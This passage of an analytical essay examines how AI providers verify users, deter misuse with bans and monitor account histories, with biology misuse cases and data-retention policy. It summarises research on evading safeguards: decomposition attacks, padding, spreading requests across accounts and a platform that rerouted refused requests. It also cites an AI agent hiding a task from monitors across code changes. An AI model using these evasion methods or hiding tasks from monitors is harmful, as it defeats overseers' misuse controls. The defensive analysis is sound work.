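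Banks and DNA suppliers also learn more about their mistakes than AI providers do. Customers complain to their bank when money disappears, while an AI provider may never hear about the harm an answer caused. A DNA supplier knows the exact sequence a customer wants and has to ship it to a physical address. The United States now has a national policy for screening DNA orders, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises research organisations to examine the policy's effects before the procurement deadlines. Such screening can back up an AI provider's own check, since someone with a dangerous design may still need a supplier to make it.

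### Five cases from biology

The hardest cases in Anthropic's September report involve scientists whose work could have helped develop biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of this kind from its own platform.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project was *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and escape immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work, but at a military research institute.

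The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid their location, and its developer built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was running development from subscriptions under new identities.

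The other four cases were just as ambiguous:

- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help.
- A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. It took about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers did not block it.
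- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The declared goal was new medicines, including painkillers, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of the proteins vague in progress reports.

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Its investigators had far more evidence than an application form provides, including long conversations, draft grants and details of the institutions, but were still uncertain about intent. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive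 science.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable dual-use potential. A CNN story carried by KEYT went further, describing all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. The figure cannot serve as a base rate either, because Anthropic does not say how many of the efforts worried it and looked only at institutions it already considered adversarial.

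Anthropic concludes from these cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases show the limits of sorting requests by content, but they are weaker evidence that verification works. Several of these scientists apparently had genuine posts and official backing, so checks of identity, affiliation and authorisation might well have confirmed everything they said. To turn them away, a provider would have had to distrust their institution or country.

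Their evasiveness is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the regions where they worked, so even a researcher with peaceful aims had to hide their location to use it. Hiding it was therefore weak evidence of malice. Telling Claude to obscure a toxin's identity is more suspicious, although a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished or officially sensitive work.

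### Admitting institutions: Rosalind and its counterparts

A provider that cannot judge a user's intent can judge the user's group instead. This works if groups differ enough in their share of malicious users and if outsiders cannot easily join or imitate the trusted group.

OpenAI decides access to its advanced biology services by institution. According to its *GPT‑Rosalind* page, API access requires an eligibility review and organisational approval. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

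In May 2026, OpenAI added a programme for defensive work. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access for trusted developers and wider access for select US government and allied partners. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds tools that screen DNA orders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development, also received access. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* page invites proposals for work such as disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and offers free use of the model.

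Selecting projects as well as people changes two numbers in the pass-rate calculation. Each member's benefit is unusually high, and few applicants will be malicious if the provider approaches known organisations directly. A small programme can then do well with an imperfect check. As it opens to more applicants, it relies more on the check to keep malicious ones out.

Anthropic's main verification route is its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to the *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, life-sciences researchers can apply through it for advanced capabilities on that model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate plan for research teams, which requires a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a lab) at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once verified, the investigator can add the lab's other researchers.

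That plan does not unlock Fable for biology, but a provider could use the same method to verify users for sensitive work. One check would cover a whole laboratory, and the person vouching for its members would know them. The provider would also rely on that person's judgement. If each lab had ten members, one malicious member in every 48 labs would be enough to cancel the benefit of full answers in the running example.

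### Nationality and government approval

Governments can also decide which groups get access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

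Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, Americans and foreigners alike, to be sure of complying. A rule that sorts people by nationality forces a provider to refuse everyone if it can't reliably check nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, where companies were just starting to depend on such models to find and fix flaws.

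The US government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. Fable 5 became widely available, while Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to Newsday. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

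An invented split of the running example shows when a rule of this kind can work. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 users live in one country and one of them is malicious, while nine of the 200 users elsewhere are malicious. Giving full answers in that country and refusing everyone else yields 799 − 300 = 499, about twice the 246 from giving everyone a partial answer, but 191 of the 200 people refused are honest. If four of the nine malicious users elsewhere pretend to be in that country, the provider does best by giving partial answers in both places, which yields 246, the same as without the rule. Anthropic's cases suggest that a rented server is often enough to fake a location.

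Government approval of named organisations is harder to fake than a location. A government may also have intelligence about an applicant that no company could obtain, while Anthropic points out that providers see misuse that governments do not. Sharing information would help both make better decisions, and it does not require banning everyone with a foreign passport.

Broad rules also affect which models people use. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argued that the order undermined the administration's own goal of exporting American AI when other countries wanted more independence from US technology. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned that release and export limits could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. If excluded users can switch to a model that is nearly as good, the restriction prevents little harm and mostly inconveniences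 honest users.

### Privacy and exclusion

Honest users lose privacy when they verify their identity, and this loss does not screen out impostors. A biologist who submits a passport links their own name to every sensitive question they ask, while an attacker who submits a stolen passport links someone else's. The burden is therefore lighter for the attacker, but a separating equilibrium requires it to be heavier.

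Stored documents are also worth stealing. The extortionists in Anthropic's report took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from one technology provider, and a Russian espionage group copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals could use documents leaked from an AI company's verification system to pass other companies' checks under false identities. An AI company can reduce this risk by having a specialist confirm users' identities and keeping only the results, though the specialist then becomes a target.

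Keeping records of conversations raises a separate privacy concern. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention, because the chikungunya platform had hidden its content by using a service that retained no data. The argument is reasonable for virus engineering, but a drug company might have equally good reasons to keep data about an unpublished molecule off anyone else's servers.

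Independent researchers face a different problem, because no institution can vouch for them. GPT-Rosalind is for organisations, and Anthropic's team plan requires a principal investigator. Money is less of an obstacle than credentials, since any researcher can apply to Anthropic's AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 of credits per project. In the running example, the 200 professionals gain a benefit of 120 from the verified tier, while the other 790 benign users miss out on 474, so most of the possible benefit remains out of reach however well the check works.

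Anthropic defends its caution in biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. Its retrained classifier again allows people without credentials to ask ordinary health and educational questions, but this helps patients and students more than independent virologists. Sponsorship, in which a recognised laboratory takes responsibility for a particular project, would be more useful to those virologists. It would let in some outsiders, but their access would depend on whom they know.

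Researchers in countries without recognised credentials have the fewest options. OpenAI opens its biodefense programme to qualified applicants worldwide, which partly answers the charge that access favours Americans and their allies, but applicants still need evidence that OpenAI can check. A small laboratory may do careful work without the enterprise security systems or formal compliance procedures that OpenAI requires for GPT-Rosalind, and laboratories in countries with the smallest public health budgets are least able to afford them. Some of these laboratories are likely to be close to the next outbreak, so refusing them could do far more harm than the loss of 0.6 that the example assigns to a missed full answer. A provider that counts every rejected applicant equally will miss this extra harm.

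## Monitoring, bans and account history

A provider usually checks an applicant's identity only once, but may then see thousands of requests from the same account. It can reassess the user as requests arrive and close the account later. The response to the first request therefore matters less, unless one answer is enough to do the harm.

### Learning from repeated requests

Suppose 20% of a malicious user's requests look suspicious, compared with 5% of a benign user's. Each suspicious request multiplies the odds of malice by 4, and each ordinary-looking one multiplies them by about 0.84. If 1% of users are malicious, a single suspicious request raises the chance that the user is malicious to only about 4%. If ten of an account's 50 requests look suspicious, the chance is about 92%.

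A classifier that is too weak to classify a single message reliably may therefore classify an account quite well. But this calculation overstates the method's accuracy because it treats the requests as independent. A malware analyst's requests look suspicious every day for the same innocent reason, so the tenth is much weaker evidence of intent than the first. A provider that ignored this would become highly confident that the analyst was malicious and ban them by mistake.

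### When a penalty deters misuse

If the provider detects misuse only after it has answered, misuse pays when

gain > chance of detection × loss if detected.

In the running example, a malicious user gains 10 from misuse. Suppose the provider detects 20% of misuse and bans the accounts responsible. If a banned user loses only 5, the burden of replacing the account, the expected loss is 1 and nobody is deterred. If the user loses 100, because the account is tied to their real identity and they cannot easily open another, the expected loss is 20, which is more than the gain.

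| Loss if detected | Detection rate needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible |
| 20 | Above 50% |
| 50 | Above 20% |
| 100 | Above 10% |

Better detection cannot make up for accounts that are very cheap to replace. Even if the provider caught every malicious user, one who gained 10 from misuse and lost 5 from the ban would still be better off.

Identity checks therefore work partly by raising the penalty for misuse, even when they reveal nothing about intent. Suppose that all ten malicious users apply under their own names and pass. The check has not screened out any of them, but each now stands to lose 100 instead of 5, so they may decide not to misuse the assistant. The deterrent fails if they can hire someone else to pass the check for 8, because they then lose only 8 when the provider closes the account.

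As with legal attestations, the risk of a mistaken penalty can drive away honest users, who gain only 1 from an answer. To deter malicious users without losing honest ones, the provider must detect misuse more than ten times as often as it wrongly punishes an honest request. If it detects 20% of misuse, the chance of a wrongful ban must be below 2% per request, whatever the penalty. A good appeals process helps because it reduces the expected loss for honest users much more than for malicious ones.

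### Why new accounts have to earn trust

*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can change their names online. In its model, players meet at random. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 and leaves the partner with −1, and if both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can see each name's past actions.

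When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat at the next meeting, and almost everyone cooperates. But a player who can freely take a new name can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a stranger. Cooperation then survives only if strangers are treated badly enough to deter this. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them.

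If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, these dues use up about 5% of the benefit of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Real newcomers bear the loss despite having done nothing wrong, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

An AI provider can deter misuse by giving new accounts only partial answers until they have a record. Suppose that building a record takes 500 ordinary requests, and that each takes a malicious user effort worth 0.1. Replacing a banned account then takes effort worth 50, which is just enough to deter malicious users at a 20% detection rate. Honest users would have made most of those requests anyway, so building a record is much less of a burden for them. This difference disappears if a malicious user can have a program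 generate the requests with almost no effort.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it may exclude poor users and still fail to deter rich ones. They also mention a bond, which users forfeit if a central authority finds that they have misbehaved. An AI provider is already such an authority, and honest users would get their money back. But a bond of 50 would exclude people who could not afford it, and a provider that kept forfeited bonds would profit from wrongly penalizing users.

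Users can also behave well to earn trust and then misuse it. The threat of a ban deters them only while they want to keep the account, so it does little to stop someone who plans to commit one large crime and leave. Simple updating makes the problem worse. In the example above, 50 ordinary-looking requests divide the odds of malice by more than 5,000, and the provider would then have to see six or seven suspicious requests before its estimate returned to 1%. Providers should limit how much a clean record counts in a user's favor, especially for their most dangerous capabilities.

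### Harmless requests that add up

A malicious user can split some harmful tasks into parts that honest people ask about every day, request them separately, and combine the answers. Better classifiers cannot prevent this if they assess requests one at a time.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much this helps an attacker. They needed questions that well-guarded models would refuse and that an attacker could not answer with a weaker, unguarded model. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that several strong models answered identically, that safety-trained Claude models refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

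In the attack, a weak model broke each question into innocuous-looking parts, put them to a strong model and worked out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. Splitting the questions raised this to 45–51%, depending on the method. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses, and answering an exam question is much easier than carrying out a harmful project.

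A standard detector that checked one request at a time could barely distinguish parts of forbidden questions from parts of permitted ones. Given one of each, it rated the part from the forbidden question as more suspicious 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%.

The researchers then gave detectors the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history of up to 400. One large model's score on the same kind of comparison rose from 71% to 86%, while the smaller trained detector's score rose only from 76% to 79%.

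A detector that scores 86% is useful, but not enough to justify a ban. If users' scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 45% of malicious users while flagging 5% of benign ones. If 1% of users are malicious, about 92% of those flagged would be benign. The provider would have good reason to refuse flagged users' dual-use requests or look more closely at them, but banning them all would mostly punish benign users.

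Monitoring works better when it keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent ones, because attackers can hide the important parts of an attack among harmless queries. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that this padding pushed the evidence out of a window of recent requests. Their own method worked better, but padding still raised its false-positive rate significantly.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes split tasks among the threats monitors should handle. It cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors that were just shown more history missed the task, but one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

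### Requests spread over several accounts

A history is useful only if the provider knows which requests came from the same user. Suppose the malicious user with 50 requests, ten of them suspicious, divides them evenly among five accounts. Judged on its own history, each account has only about a 4% chance of being malicious, compared with 92% for a single account with all 50 requests.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to reconnect such requests by their content. In the GTG-1002 case, which had thirty targets, Anthropic pieced together the evidence from separate sessions. The researchers' monitor tries to do this automatically:

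1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from all users.
3. If the request or its group looks suspicious enough, another model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

In simulated traffic with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of hidden attack campaigns, compared with 55% for a standard monitor. Both refused something in 1.47% of benign conversations. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, and the standard one caught 75% with a similar share of false alarms.

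The new monitor is an improvement, but its advantage may be smaller in real traffic, where attacks are probably much rarer. It also refuses something in 1.47% of benign conversations, which is a lot compared with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers would have refused. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem. But in two months of testing by six attackers, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts.

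Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* why judging requests by content alone may not be enough. Suppose an attacker splits a harmful task into parts, 20 honest users also request each part, and nothing distinguishes them from the attacker. To be sure of stopping the task, the provider has to block one part for everyone, which means refusing 20 honest requests. If it does this only half the time, it refuses ten honest requests on average and half the attacks succeed. In general, if the provider is willing to refuse *B* honest requests and would have to refuse *D* to be sure of stopping the attack, the attack's lowest possible success rate is 1 − *B*/*D*.

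Account history can improve this trade-off. If honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, the provider can block unfamiliar accounts, much as Friedman and Resnick's players distrust newcomers. In the researchers' data, blocking unfamiliar accounts stopped every attack at the first attempt and refused about 0.8% of honest requests for the same parts. When honest users also had new accounts, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of those honest requests.

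Even in the favourable case, attackers succeed more often when they can try again. If the provider refuses no more than 1% of honest requests, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical defences on programming tasks. One of them, *TwinGate* (2026), is designed for traffic that the provider cannot trace to users and had outperformed earlier methods in its own tests. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On unfamiliar kinds of task, every defence that stayed within these limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

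The tasks and traffic were artificial, so these figures do not measure how often real attacks succeed. But the mathematical result means that a provider facing this kind of attack needs either evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, or a way to make new identities difficult or expensive to obtain.

Attackers can also divide a task among several providers and combine the answers on their own computer, so no provider sees the whole history. If providers shared information about the people they ban, a ban would be a greater loss and so a better deterrent. But one company's mistake could then lock an honest user out of every major assistant.

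### What the ban figures show

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many. These figures cover all sorts of violations, including use from unsupported countries. They are also totals of accounts rather than people, so someone who opens a new account after every ban is counted each time, and the bans may not stop them.

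Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. Nearly 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. More than 42,000 bans were probably wrongful, because some honest users will not have appealed. If the share of all bans that were wrongful matched the share of appeals that succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That estimate is probably too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

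Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports about particular operations they have disrupted. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic assesses uplift by how much AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions.

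*67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. The headline is misleading because Anthropic analysed only a tiny fraction of the accounts it banned. Figures like these also leave out undetected misuse, so they cannot provide the detection rate that the deterrence formula requires.

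### Keeping records and protecting privacy

Comparing requests over time requires a record of them. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's responses.

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with Fable 5, including for customers who were used to zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic says it automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It also says reviewers cannot alter the log of who has looked at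 the data.

Anthropic's verified tiers for cybersecurity also require data retention, except for organisations already exempt from it for Fable or Mythos (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic says the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and that the company can narrow or withdraw a member's access.

Data retention has an advantage over passport checks as a way to screen users, because the records can expose malicious users and are less of a threat to honest ones. But many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Some have strict rules about who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports, and letting another company store such data can require them to change contracts and notify all their own customers.

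Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, proposed a compromise in which customers could store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems would search the records for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

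OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated monitoring can compare related interactions without letting staff read them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. In Axios's example, the system might detect that a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access in another.

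The two systems differ in who receives the alerts. Under Anthropic's plan, they go to the customer, which has to find staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This should work well when an employee misuses the model or a thief uses stolen credentials, because the customer wants to stop them, but it works badly if the customer is malicious. However, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under existing zero-retention agreements, which may give it some basis for acting on its own.

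OpenAI can act against a malicious customer, but may have to do so without seeing what the customer wrote. Honest customers can appeal and choose to share the relevant records. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer when investigating or preventing severe risks, and people may then review the content its classifiers flag. These protections are for businesses and developers, and according to Axios, OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its free or paid consumer plans.

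Keeping messages for only 30 days protects privacy but helps patient attackers. If a malicious user spreads 50 requests evenly over 100 days, a 30-day record contains only 15 of them. With three suspicious requests among the 15, the chance that the user is malicious is about 8%, compared with 92% given the full history. Keeping suspicion scores longer than the messages would recover some of this evidence, but the scores would not show that several harmless-looking requests were parts of the same task.

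An account can also be hard to replace even when the provider doesn't know who owns it. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that checks people's identities and certifies one pseudonym per person. The intermediary adds a cryptographic signature to each pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so even the intermediary can't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. A provider that required such a pseudonym could make a ban permanent without knowing the user's name. People could still borrow someone else's identity to get another pseudonym, and investigators would find it harder to trace criminals.

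### Harm that no later penalty can undo

A ban can only prevent harm that the user would have caused later. In January 2025, a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recount that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He died in the attack, so no later penalty on his account could have affected him.

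Monitoring might stop such a person if the requests revealed the plan in time, but deterrence would not. Deterrence also fails when someone expects to gain more than any penalty could take away. If a single answer is enough to cause a disaster, the provider cannot wait for a history to build up. It has to decide whether to answer the first request, using the same estimates of harm, benefit and base rate as a provider that keeps no records. If it later discovers that it gave a user instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, it can close the account, but the user will still have the instructions.
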